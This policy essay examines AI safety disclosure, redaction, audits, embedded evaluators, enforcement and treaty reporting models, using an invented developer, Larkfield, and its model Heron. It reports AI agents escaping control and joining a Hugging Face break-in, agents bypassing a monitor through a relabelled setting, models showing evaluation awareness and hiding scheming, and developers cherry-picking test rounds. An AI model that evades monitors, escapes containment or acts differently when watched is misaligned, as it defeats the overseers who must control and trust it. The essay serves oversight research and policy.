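| **Model** | Heron 3.2, tested with safeguards on and off | Adds how we removed the safeguards | A thief who stole Heron could use the same method |
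| **Task** | Find a flaw that lets an intruder log in without a password, in 40 widely used remote-management products | Names all 40 products and their versions | One product still has its flaw |
| **Threshold** | Flaws in at least 4 of 40 products with safeguards off, which we set before testing | Identical | Withholding it would protect nobody |
| **Result** | Off: 12 of 40 (95% interval 17 to 47%). On: 3 of 40 (2 to 20%) | Adds the result for each product | The individual results would identify the unrepaired product |
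| **Method** | Free code-analysis tools; up to ten hours per product; two weeks improving the prompts | Adds the prompts, tool settings and logs of every attempt | The prompts may work on other companies' models |
| **Safeguards** | Two of five failed. We have repaired one, and only customers we have checked can use Heron for this work while we repair the other | Names both and includes the requests that got past them | One of them still does not work |
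| **Training** | We removed one paragraph to protect a trade secret. It describes a training method and contains no test results | Includes the paragraph | Rivals could copy the method |
| **Possible misuse** | Heron was on sale for a month before we found this ability. Four accounts may have used it, and we have reported them | Adds account details and logs | Publication would expose the customers, who may be innocent, or warn the guilty |
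| **Next update** | We will name the products when the last maker issues its repair, or in 60 days at the latest | Adds the maker's repair timetable | Attackers would learn how long they have |

The list of products would help an attacker considerably, even though it looks harmless. The 11 makers that issued repairs have probably announced them. Anyone with the full list could cross off the repaired products and would know that one of the remaining 29 had a serious flaw.

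Because of the 60-day limit, Larkfield may name a product that still has its flaw. By then hospitals will have had 150 days to act on the government's private warnings, and publication would reach any hospital that missed them.

Attackers can learn from the public entry that one safeguard still fails. That risk is small while only vetted customers can use Heron for this work, and customers can press Larkfield to repair the safeguard only if they know it fails. Readers also learn the score, the threshold and the test conditions, so they can ask why Larkfield set the threshold at 4 and how Heron stayed on sale for a month before anyone noticed.

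The public entry doesn't include enough detail to reproduce the result, but government testers can reproduce it from the confidential version. They can also check that the public entry describes the confidential version fairly, which is much easier if both have the same rows in the same order.

### Worst-case scenarios for chemical plants

The United States has faced this problem before. In 1990, Congress required plants that held large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals to plan for accidents and file their plans with the EPA. The first plans were due in June 1999, and about 15,000 plants filed one. Each plan described a worst case, the release from a single tank or pipe that would reach farthest, and estimated how many people lived within that distance. The law required the plans to be public, and the EPA intended to put them on the internet.

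The FBI and the chemical industry objected that terrorists could search such a database for the plants where an attack would kill the most people. The EPA agreed to leave the scenarios off its website. But anyone could still have requested the whole database under the Freedom of Information Act and posted it online. To prevent this, Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act in August 1999, which exempted the scenarios from such requests for a year. During that year, the government had to weigh the risk of attacks against the safety benefits of openness and write permanent rules.

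Under the rules published in August 2000, people could still read the scenarios on paper in at least 50 federal reading rooms. They had to show identification and could take notes but not make copies. Each person could read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month, regardless of where the plants were, and for any number of plants that could affect the area where that person lived or worked. The EPA would also tell people whether an accident might reach a particular address. The plants had to hold public meetings about their scenarios, although small businesses could post a notice instead.

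A family living near a chlorine tank could still learn about the danger and ask the plant what it was doing about it. But the public lost the ability to compare plants. At ten scenarios a month, one person would need 125 years to read all 15,000. A journalist could not easily list the plants that endangered the most people, and residents could not easily discover that a similar plant elsewhere had switched to a safer chemical. Officials who released the scenarios without authority faced fines. Qualified researchers could get the full data but were not allowed to reveal the plants' identities.

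That was a serious loss, because comparison is probably what gave the Toxics Release Inventory much of its effect on polluters. But a ranking that embarrassed the most dangerous plants would also have served as a list of targets, and Congress could not allow one use without the other. After the attacks of September 2001, the EPA took the rest of the plans off its website, including sections on accident prevention that it had been willing to publish a year earlier.

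The reading rooms could be a model for handling AI findings that are dangerous mainly in bulk. One failed safeguard may be safe to discuss, but a searchable list of every failure at every company would show attackers how to get past safeguards. A law could let any researcher see the details for a few models and reserve the full collection for people the government has vetted.

For biology, a rule to publish everything after 90 days would be a mistake. The reason for keeping a software flaw secret mostly disappears once the maker repairs it, which can happen within weeks. But a chemical plant can't easily remove its hazard, so the reason for withholding its accident scenario may last as long as the plant. A model's ability to explain how to make a pathogen is closer to the plant's hazard, especially if the developer has released the weights.

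### Accurate reports that mislead

A developer can also mislead readers without redacting or misstating anything, most simply by leaving out a test. The Chinese company Alibaba reported in its model card for Qwen2 that the model seldom complied with requests involving crime, fraud, pornography or privacy. Bowen and colleagues point out that this evaluation was cursory. It did not cover weapons, but a reader who saw a table of low figures under a safety heading might not have noticed.

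Repeating a test and reporting only the best round is harder to detect. If Heron's true success rate in the mock hospital attack is 30%, and Larkfield's threshold is still five successes in 20 attempts, one round of 20 has a 24% chance of falling below the threshold. The chance that at least one of five rounds falls below it is 74%, and Larkfield could truthfully publish only that round. The state laws' ban on misleading statements may not cover rounds that the developer never mentions.

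To prevent this, the law could require a developer to list every test it started for each risk in its framework, including those it repeated or abandoned, and to give each test's result or explain why there is none. Employees and auditors could compare the list with the company's computing records. Some developers will complain that they run hundreds of informal experiments, so the rule would need to exclude trials that played no part in a decision about the model.

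Developers sometimes publish results that are too vague for readers to use. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta's public account of its chemical and biological tests of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, was a single sentence saying that Meta had not detected "a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Readers could not tell how much uplift Meta would have considered meaningful, or whether it had tested the model with its safeguards on. Google reported that Gemini 1.5 refused requests more often than earlier models but gave no rates, so the claim would have been true even if refusals had risen only from 2% to 3%.

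The remedy is to require a number and a threshold beside every verdict. Words such as "low", "limited" and "improved" should have a definition or a comparison in the same table. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of its models for some tests without saying how often that version refused requests, which a single percentage would have shown.

A complete report can still be so long that readers miss a result. Suppose Larkfield publishes 250 pages with 60 test results, 59 of them reassuring, and puts the hospital attack on page 183. A security researcher may find it after a few days, but a hospital manager choosing a product probably never will. Illinois's machine-readable summaries should help, because researchers could write software to extract every result that crossed a threshold.

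A limit on length would give the developer an excuse to leave things out. The law could instead require a first page that lists the results closest to or above their thresholds, any safeguard that failed, and any score that rose markedly since the previous version. Larkfield would then have to report the hospital attack on page one, though the rest of its report could be any length.

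## Judging whether the findings are adequate, and enforcing the duty

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, publishes everything it should. It reports on page one that its model Heron, with a commercial scanner attached and its safeguards on, took over a mock hospital network in 5 of 20 attempts. Somebody still has to judge three separate things to decide whether Larkfield has done enough.

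The simplest question is compliance, or whether Larkfield did what it promised in its own safety framework. Soundness is whether the tests were good enough to support Larkfield's conclusions. Somebody also has to decide whether the risk that remains with every safeguard in place is acceptable.

A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another. Larkfield kept its promises when it first released Heron, but its tests were unsound because they left out the scanner. A rival that skips a promised test on a model too weak to hurt anyone breaks its promise without endangering the public. Even a perfect test would establish only how often Heron succeeds, which leaves open whether hospitals should have to tolerate that success rate.

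Judging compliance means comparing the framework with the company's records. Judging soundness is harder because it requires agreed testing methods, many of which don't exist yet. Acceptable risk depends on how much danger the public should bear in return for a useful product, and skill in testing doesn't give anyone the authority to decide that. Stelling and colleagues found that developers' frameworks offer little guidance on this.

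| Judge | Compliance | Soundness | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Knows the facts but is judging itself | Has most of the expertise, and a product to sell | Decides by default |
| **Regulator** | Can check if it has a right to the records | Can repeat tests if it has the staff | Can decide on the public's behalf, if the law lets it |
| **Paid auditor** | Compares records with the framework | Judges this only if the law or the contract requires it | Has no authority to decide |
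| **Embedded evaluator** | Sees what staff do every day | Can test the company's live systems | Can raise the alarm |
| **Court** | Can compel documents and testimony | Relies on experts whom the two sides hire | Can weigh harm against benefit, usually after the harm |

The three state laws largely leave the developer to decide what counts as a sound test and an acceptable risk. The EU's AI Act requires state-of-the-art testing, so the European Commission can find a test inadequate even if the developer ran it exactly as promised. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine a developer that refuses.

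### What a compliance review can settle

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Homewood, Williams and colleagues propose that an independent outside body check whether a company follows its safety framework. They expect such reviews to make companies keep more of their promises and to reassure staff and outsiders. The reviews would cost money, expose sensitive information to more people and sometimes embarrass the company. The paper describes minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions.

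Even this narrow task requires interpretation, as a dispute over OpenAI's model GPT-5.3-Codex showed in February 2026. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" cyber capability, as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI violated California's SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required at that level. According to Fortune, OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and it did not believe this one could.

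OpenAI may have been right about what it originally meant, but it interpreted its own ambiguous sentence when it had a product to release. An outside reviewer could have settled the meaning beforehand.

A reviewer also has to decide how much to check. Suppose Larkfield promised that a person would read every alarm about its internal AI agents, and there were 300 alarms last year. If staff skipped 15 of them and the reviewer examines 30 records at random, she has an 80% chance of finding at least one skipped alarm. If they skipped only three, her chance is 27%. Her report should therefore state how many records she examined. It should also state who chose them, because finding no skipped alarms would mean very little if Larkfield had picked the records.

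Illinois will make reviews of this kind compulsory from 1 January 2028, when SB 315 will require each large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with its section on frameworks. An auditor of Larkfield would check that its framework covers the subjects listed in the statute and that Larkfield followed the framework. She would not have to judge whether success in a quarter of attempts was a sensible threshold. If Larkfield had promised an outside assessment of its safeguards, she could confirm that the assessment took place, but not necessarily that it was done well.

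An annual audit is also slow for a product that changes every two weeks. If Larkfield breaks a promise in January, the product may have been updated 20 times by the time the auditor reports it. The audit should still improve behaviour somewhat, because the developer has to publish it, and staff who expect an auditor have a reason to write down what they decided and why.

### California's rules for auditors

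California has regulated AI auditors but has not required anyone to hire them. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which Mondaq calls the country's first regulatory framework for AI auditors.

AB 1405 covers audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. From 2029, anyone selling these audits in California must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. An auditor must turn down a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It cannot review its own earlier work or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the same subject at the client during the previous 12 months.

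Each audit report must describe the audit's scope, results, supporting evidence and limitations, and how to fix any deficiencies. It must also state whether the client followed its internal safety standards. Auditors must keep their reports for ten years. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

SB 813 adds an optional higher tier of auditor, the "independent verification organisation". To qualify, an auditor must show the agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying the right measures and methods for doing so. This requirement brings the auditor's role closer to judging whether the findings are sound. Once qualified, the auditor must report each year on its methods and any funding that bears on its independence.

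Under SB 813, if somebody sues a developer over harm that its model caused, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq calls the phrase unclear but says courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. That gives developers a reason to volunteer, but it could also create demand for the cheapest favourable audit available. Much depends on how strict the agency is about who qualifies as an auditor.

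The agency must also limit duplicated work by accepting audits that meet substantially similar requirements, after checking them for gaps, so Larkfield might be able to use part of its Illinois audit in California.

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites, among other reasons, AI agents that had worked together to defeat companies' security protocols. The agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the deadline for opening the registry.

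Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. For now, a frontier developer in California can still do that, because neither law requires it to have an audit.

### Evaluators with a desk in the office

Most outside evaluators have tested models over an internet connection before release. They can't see which tasks the company gives its own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, or whether anyone reads the alarms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators access comparable to an employee's, usually inside the company's offices.

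METR has tried this twice. The first time, in March 2026, David Rein spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. The monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing one software setting changed the label, so an agent's activity could bypass the monitor completely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An auditor who read only the monitoring policy would have had little chance of finding it.

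The second attempt followed the break-in at Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, went to OpenAI to investigate how its agents had behaved. They had planned two days on site but needed six, and OpenAI agreed to the extra visits. The investigators could not query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly. There was so much material that they delegated substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

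Access during training also matters, because an evaluator who sees only the finished model would miss how its behavior changed and may not see signs that were visible earlier. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, whose outputs expressed awareness of being evaluated in 2% of cases early in one phase of training and in more than 20% later. Scheming can also increase during training and then become hidden if the model learns to describe its reasoning in innocent terms.

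A developer's own tests can also miss serious problems. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in "Hacker-Opus", a reward-seeking model that showed a strong tendency to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

The paper sets out options for each part of an embedded assessment. Four of them largely determine how much the public benefits from the assessment.

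| | Options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Documents; interviews and meetings; direct use of monitors, sandboxes and internal models | All of these, on a par with staff who do similar work, and a reason for any refusal |
| **Timing** | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after set events; unannounced; continuous | Continuous, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
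| **Publication** | Nothing; a statement that the review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| **Escalation** | None; a senior employee; the board; a government body | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually government if the company's own bodies fail to act |

The developer could redact sensitive information from the quarterly report, but the evaluator would control the rest of the text and say whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. This rule is better than the one in the state laws, which leave redactions to the developer. The developer would also publish which recommendations it accepted and how it planned to carry them out.

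Some of the paper's suggestions for reassuring developers would weaken the scheme, such as an exit clause that would let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish. A developer could then complete the favourable reviews and abandon the others, the kind of selective disclosure that Polinsky and Shavell predict. The paper's recommendations do not include the clause, and any law on embedded assessments should prohibit it.

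Legal exposure is a more reasonable worry. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach there. An evaluator's notes could end up in court the same way. As long as embedded assessments remain voluntary, a developer that invites evaluators in takes on risks that a more secretive competitor avoids. Making the assessments compulsory would remove that disadvantage.

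Charnock and colleagues compare continuous assessment to the work of government inspectors stationed at American nuclear plants, at least two per plant, and at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. A nuclear plant can't ask its inspectors to leave, whereas METR worked at Anthropic and OpenAI only with the companies' permission. The chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive promised "ongoing access", but neither company has fulfilled its commitment yet.

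### Who chooses the auditor

Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, CalMatters reports. This is unusually good evidence, because an evaluator has little to gain by admitting to such pressure.

An evaluator can face this pressure even if it charges no fees. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that companies METR works with give it computing credits and access to models before release. An evaluator cannot do its job without this access, so it might soften a sentence or accept a narrow scope without being asked. AB 1405's ban on conflicts of interest probably won't help much, because if an ordinary client relationship counted as a conflict, no client could lawfully choose its own auditor.

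A state could instead assign auditors to developers. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Under the existing system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

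The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the assignment itself contributed. Repeating a measurement is also harder for an AI model than for smoke, and METR's three weeks of work at Anthropic, for example, would be hard to check. Gujarat had plenty of auditors to choose from, whereas only a few organisations can currently assess a frontier developer, so the state might end up assigning the same people the developer would have hired.

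Assignment would still help in that case, because an evaluator could publish a harsh report without losing its next job. The state could choose evaluators from a list of qualified organisations, appoint each for a fixed term, and pay them from a fund that all large developers contribute to. Developers could object to an evaluator over a conflict of interest or a security problem, but not because they disliked its last report. Officials should also recheck a sample of findings, as the researchers did in Gujarat, since an auditor with a guaranteed income may get lazy.

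### California's November proposals

California is now considering a version of this. In September, Newsom ordered recommendations on outside evaluators, verification of safety frameworks, a "kill switch" and wider incident reporting, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Government Operations Agency produced the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the state's emergency office and four outside experts. Its proposals have no legal force unless the legislature acts on them.

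The report mainly recommends that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), developers would also have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence or expertise, and would consider assigning evaluations itself.

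These changes would let Californian officials judge soundness and acceptable risk for the first time. Under the present law, they have to accept Larkfield's threshold of a quarter of attempts, however lax it seems. With a state standard, they could tell Larkfield that a success rate of one in 20 was too high. But they would need a defensible way to choose the threshold, and licensing more auditors won't provide one. The report suggests drawing on national and international standards, which are unfinished.

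Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and more kinds of incident would count. In the earlier example of the death in Dublin, Larkfield's ordinary report to California would be due on Wednesday 3 March, a day before its reports to New York and Illinois, instead of on Tuesday 16 March.

The state could also order a developer to halt a model at once if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. Heron's record against mock hospitals would probably not qualify as an imminent catastrophic threat, so officials would also need milder powers, such as ordering Larkfield to block the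 scanner until it had better safeguards.

CalMatters reports that the state would fund CalCompute, a public computing service, partly through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. If the surcharge rose with the fee, it would add more to the cost of a thorough audit than to that of a quick one. A flat charge on large developers would avoid this.

Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". His promise does not include licensed verifiers, which may be the hardest part to set up. Anthropic welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation, but did not endorse every recommendation.

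### Who can bring a case

Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the statute gives private parties no right to sue over noncompliance. Whistleblowers can still sue over retaliation. The California Legislature also exempted incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't use those documents to find violations that the attorney general has missed.

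No enforcement case under SB 53 is publicly known, even after the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office is monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws, which presumably include SB 53. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, and no fine is publicly known yet.

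A year is too short to conclude that nobody will enforce these laws. But a maximum fine matters little to a company that doesn't expect to pay it. If Larkfield thought it had a 5% chance of paying SB 53's maximum of $1 million for skipping a test, the expected cost would be $50,000, probably less than it would lose by delaying a release for a day.

### The case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but he relied on older and more general laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law.

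The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta uses OpenAI's public statements as evidence. He alleges that the company assured people it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain them, but that it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. Judging this claim would be similar to a compliance review, except that a court would compare the company's conduct with all its public statements, not only its formal framework.

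A public nuisance interferes with rights shared by a whole community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the state's argument that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A judge who accepted that argument would be deciding what risk is acceptable, which neither SB 53 nor any Californian regulator currently does.

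OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct such behaviour since the attack. Its spokesperson told CBS News that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He also said OpenAI had cooperated constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. His statement to the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions.

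OpenAI is right that other developers have had similar failures. That may be a good argument for regulating the whole industry, but it does not answer the allegation that OpenAI's own assurances were misleading. The state also faces difficulties, because it must show that the statements were likely to deceive people, and it must persuade a judge to apply nuisance law to software experiments. No court has ruled on either claim.

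The number of incidents is perhaps the most useful thing the case has revealed so far. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. The incidents were not all cyberattacks, and many may have been minor. But at least 53 would have remained unknown to the public without an investigation, and SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most of them.

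Even an investigator with subpoenas may struggle to get the details. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI describes its engagement as constructive, which implicitly disputes his account. A routine right to unredacted records, like the one in the November proposals, would make such disputes less likely.

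The state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and to make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants could together owe up to $400,000. If it counted one violation for every Californian who saw a misleading statement, the total could be enormous. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models could well matter more than a $400,000 penalty.

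If Bonta wins on deception, developers will have a reason to say less about safety, since they can't break assurances they never gave. A law that makes them publish specific commitments would limit that reaction. Laws that require statements therefore work best together with laws that punish false ones.

### Clinical trials and unenforced deadlines

American clinical trials show what can happen when officials rarely enforce a duty to publish. Since 2007, federal law has required the sponsors of many trials to post their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of collecting the main data. Sponsors that don't can be fined more than $10,000 a day. The law had much the same purpose as the AI laws, because companies and researchers had been publishing favourable trials and leaving others unpublished.

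Compliance was poor from the start. In *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2015), Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues examined 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and that the law probably covered. Sponsors had posted results for only 13% of them within a year of the trial's end, and for 38% by September 2013.

A clearer federal rule took effect in 2017. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) then checked 4,209 trials whose results were due, in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of the trials, and either on time or late for 64%. That is better than before, but the two studies used different samples, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the new rule. They also found that compliance had stopped improving in mid-2018.

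The Food and Drug Administration, which enforces the duty, had not fined anyone by then. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. It had earlier sent preliminary warning letters to some sponsors, most of whom then supplied the missing results. Letters cost almost nothing to send, so the agency's restraint is hard to defend.

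AI regulators have an easier job than regulators of clinical trials in some respects. They have a handful of large developers to watch, whereas thousands of organisations run trials. DeVito and colleagues found that drug companies complied more often than universities and hospitals, and that sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few, probably because they had staff to handle compliance. Frontier developers have such staff too, so most of them will probably publish on time.

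Punctuality is a weak test of an AI report, however. A trial sponsor has to fill in set fields, such as the number of patients and the main outcome, so an official can easily see if a result is missing. Larkfield, by contrast, could meet every deadline under the state laws with a summary that hardly anyone could use. If AI regulators measured compliance by counting reports and checking dates, as these studies did, they could record nearly 100% compliance and learn little about the tests.

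Still, they should start by checking whether reports arrive on time. Goldacre's group at Oxford runs a public tracker that lists every overdue trial and calculates the fines the government could have imposed. A state office could publish a similar list for frontier developers, showing when each report was due, when it arrived and which required items it lacked. It could send a warning letter the day after a missed deadline. This work would take one or two people, and the office could spend the rest of its budget on checking whether the reports were true.

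## How these duties compare with international duties to observe, assess and report risks

Suppose hospitals in Kenya run the remote-management software that Heron can break into. Larkfield, the invented company that built Heron, may have to tell EU officials but not Kenyan ones. Governments have faced this problem before with oil spills, epidemics and radiation. They have promised one another to watch for such dangers, assess them and share what they find, and some of those promises have been in place long enough to judge how well they work.

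### The law of the sea

The closest model for an AI law is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a treaty of 1982 with about 170 parties. The United Nations' *Protection and Preservation of the Marine Environment* gives the text of the three articles that matter most:

- **Article 204** tells states to try, "as far as practicable", to observe, measure, evaluate and analyse the risks or effects of marine pollution by recognised scientific methods. They must also keep watch on the effects of any activity they permit or engage in.
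- **Article 205** makes them publish the results or give them to the competent international organisations, which "should make them available to all States".
- **Article 206** applies when a state has "reasonable grounds for believing" that a planned activity under its jurisdiction or control may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes to the sea. The state must assess the effects as far as practicable and communicate the results in the same way.

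Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, Article 206 works like an evaluation before release, Article 204 like post-deployment monitoring and Article 205 like a transparency report. The monitoring duty covers activities that a state permits as well as those it carries out itself, so a government must also monitor the effects of an oil platform it has licensed. Article 198 works like an incident-reporting rule, since a state that learns of actual or imminent pollution damage must immediately notify the states it thinks likely to be affected.

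Blitza's *Assessment of potential effects of activities*, a legal commentary on Article 206, argues that "reasonable grounds" is an objective test rather than a matter of what each government believes, and that a state may not stay ignorant of foreseeable harm. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) took the same view in its *Advisory Opinion* (2024) on climate change. The tribunal called the evaluation an "objective determination based on facts and scientific knowledge", according to *ITLOS delivers unanimous advisory opinion on obligations of UNCLOS Parties*, a summary by the law firm Fietta. Under Article 206, evidence of danger therefore creates a duty to assess, which California's rule on internal-use summaries does not impose.

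"As far as practicable" affects how thorough the assessment must be, but does not excuse a state from making one. Scanlon and Beckman (2018), in *Assessing Environmental Impact and the Duty to Cooperate*, think the phrase is probably there to allow for the limited means of developing countries. A poor state could commission a shorter study of a new port than a rich state would. An AI law could likewise require fewer tests from a small developer, but still require some.

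The articles have serious gaps. They don't list what an assessment must contain. Blitza points out that a state need not consult its neighbours or even send them the report, since it can instead publish it or give it to an organisation. If the organisation then doesn't share the report, the state has arguably still complied, because the treaty only says that the organisation "should" share it. Norway's stricter 1973 draft would have required a state to file a statement before the activity began, send it to other states whose interests might suffer, and consult them if they asked.

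An agreement on marine biodiversity that took effect in January 2026 partly fixes this for the high seas. It sets out steps for screening a project, consulting the public, publishing the assessment and monitoring the effects.

### Seven reefs and a missing assessment

From the end of 2013, China built about 12.8 million square metres of new land on seven coral reefs in the South China Sea. The Philippines challenged this under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and an arbitral tribunal issued its award in July 2016. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016) contains the fullest application so far of the convention's Article 206 to a state that did not share its assessment, if it had made one.

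The tribunal readily found that, given the scale of the construction, China could not reasonably have doubted that the work might cause significant harm. China therefore had to prepare an assessment and communicate it.

Chinese officials had said repeatedly that they had carried out thorough studies, but neither the tribunal, its experts nor the Philippines could find one that met the requirements. They did find two short documents from China's State Oceanic Administration. The tribunal compared these with China's own law on environmental assessments, which requires an "objective, open and impartial" assessment with projections of the damage, and neither met that standard. The tribunal asked China directly for a copy of any assessment, and China did not supply one.

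Even so, the tribunal declined to decide whether China had made an assessment. It found a breach of Article 206 because China had not communicated one.

Scanlon and Beckman criticise the tribunal for giving no guidance on what an adequate assessment would have contained. They also object that it did not closely apply the wording of Article 205. The award describes a duty to report to international organisations and omits the option of publishing instead.

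The tribunal was arguably too generous to China as well. In a 2015 case about a Costa Rican road along the border with Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) had held that a state's assertion that it had made an assessment was not evidence that it had done so. The tribunal quoted that decision but still declined to find against China because of China's assertions. An AI regulator that likewise accepted a developer's unsupported claim of thorough testing would learn very little.

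The tribunal did better at checking China's scientific claims. It appointed independent experts, who compared what Chinese scientists had written with satellite and aerial photographs. For example, the scientists said that the builders had tried to avoid the months when certain fish spawn, but the photographs showed construction in those months. An international body could not check an AI developer's claims this way, because photographs of a data centre don't reveal what the model inside it can do. It would need access to the developer, or to evaluators who have that access.

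Other cases suggest that judges are much more willing to condemn a state for a missing document than for a weak one. In 2010 the ICJ decided a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on their shared river. It held that Uruguay should have informed their joint river commission before authorising the mills, but it rejected Argentina's complaints about the quality of Uruguay's assessment. The court said each state could decide for itself what an assessment should contain, taking into account the project's size and likely effects and the need for due diligence. Blitza concludes that tribunals will seldom find a breach unless a state made no assessment or a clearly inadequate one.

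In 2003, after Malaysia complained about Singapore's land reclamation, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered the two governments to set up a group of independent experts to study the effects. Two governments that disagreed about an AI model could do the same, so that both would have the same test results even if they still disagreed about what the results meant.

A finding of breach may change little. China rejected the South China Sea arbitration throughout, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration. The artificial islands it built are still there, and no international police force exists to remove them.

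### Reporting an outbreak within a day

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state, deal better with urgent news. A health ministry that learns of an unusual outbreak asks four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

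If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. It must report even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza without applying the test. States should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so they should notify the WHO within three days of a report reaching the national authorities. New York gives AI developers about the same amount of time, but a health ministry doesn't have to establish that anyone caused the outbreak or that a disaster has occurred.

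The WHO can also act on unofficial information, such as a press report or a message from a doctor. It asks the government concerned to verify the report, and the government must send a first reply within 24 hours. According to the WHO's timeline, it asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020 and received information on 3 January, after the deadline, which the treaty cannot force a government to meet.

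To encourage states to report candidly, the regulations limit what the WHO passes on. The WHO normally does not make a state's notification generally available to other states until, for example, it has declared an international emergency, confirmed that the disease is spreading across borders, or obtained evidence that control measures are unlikely to work. It can also speak publicly if news of the event is already out and people need reliable information.

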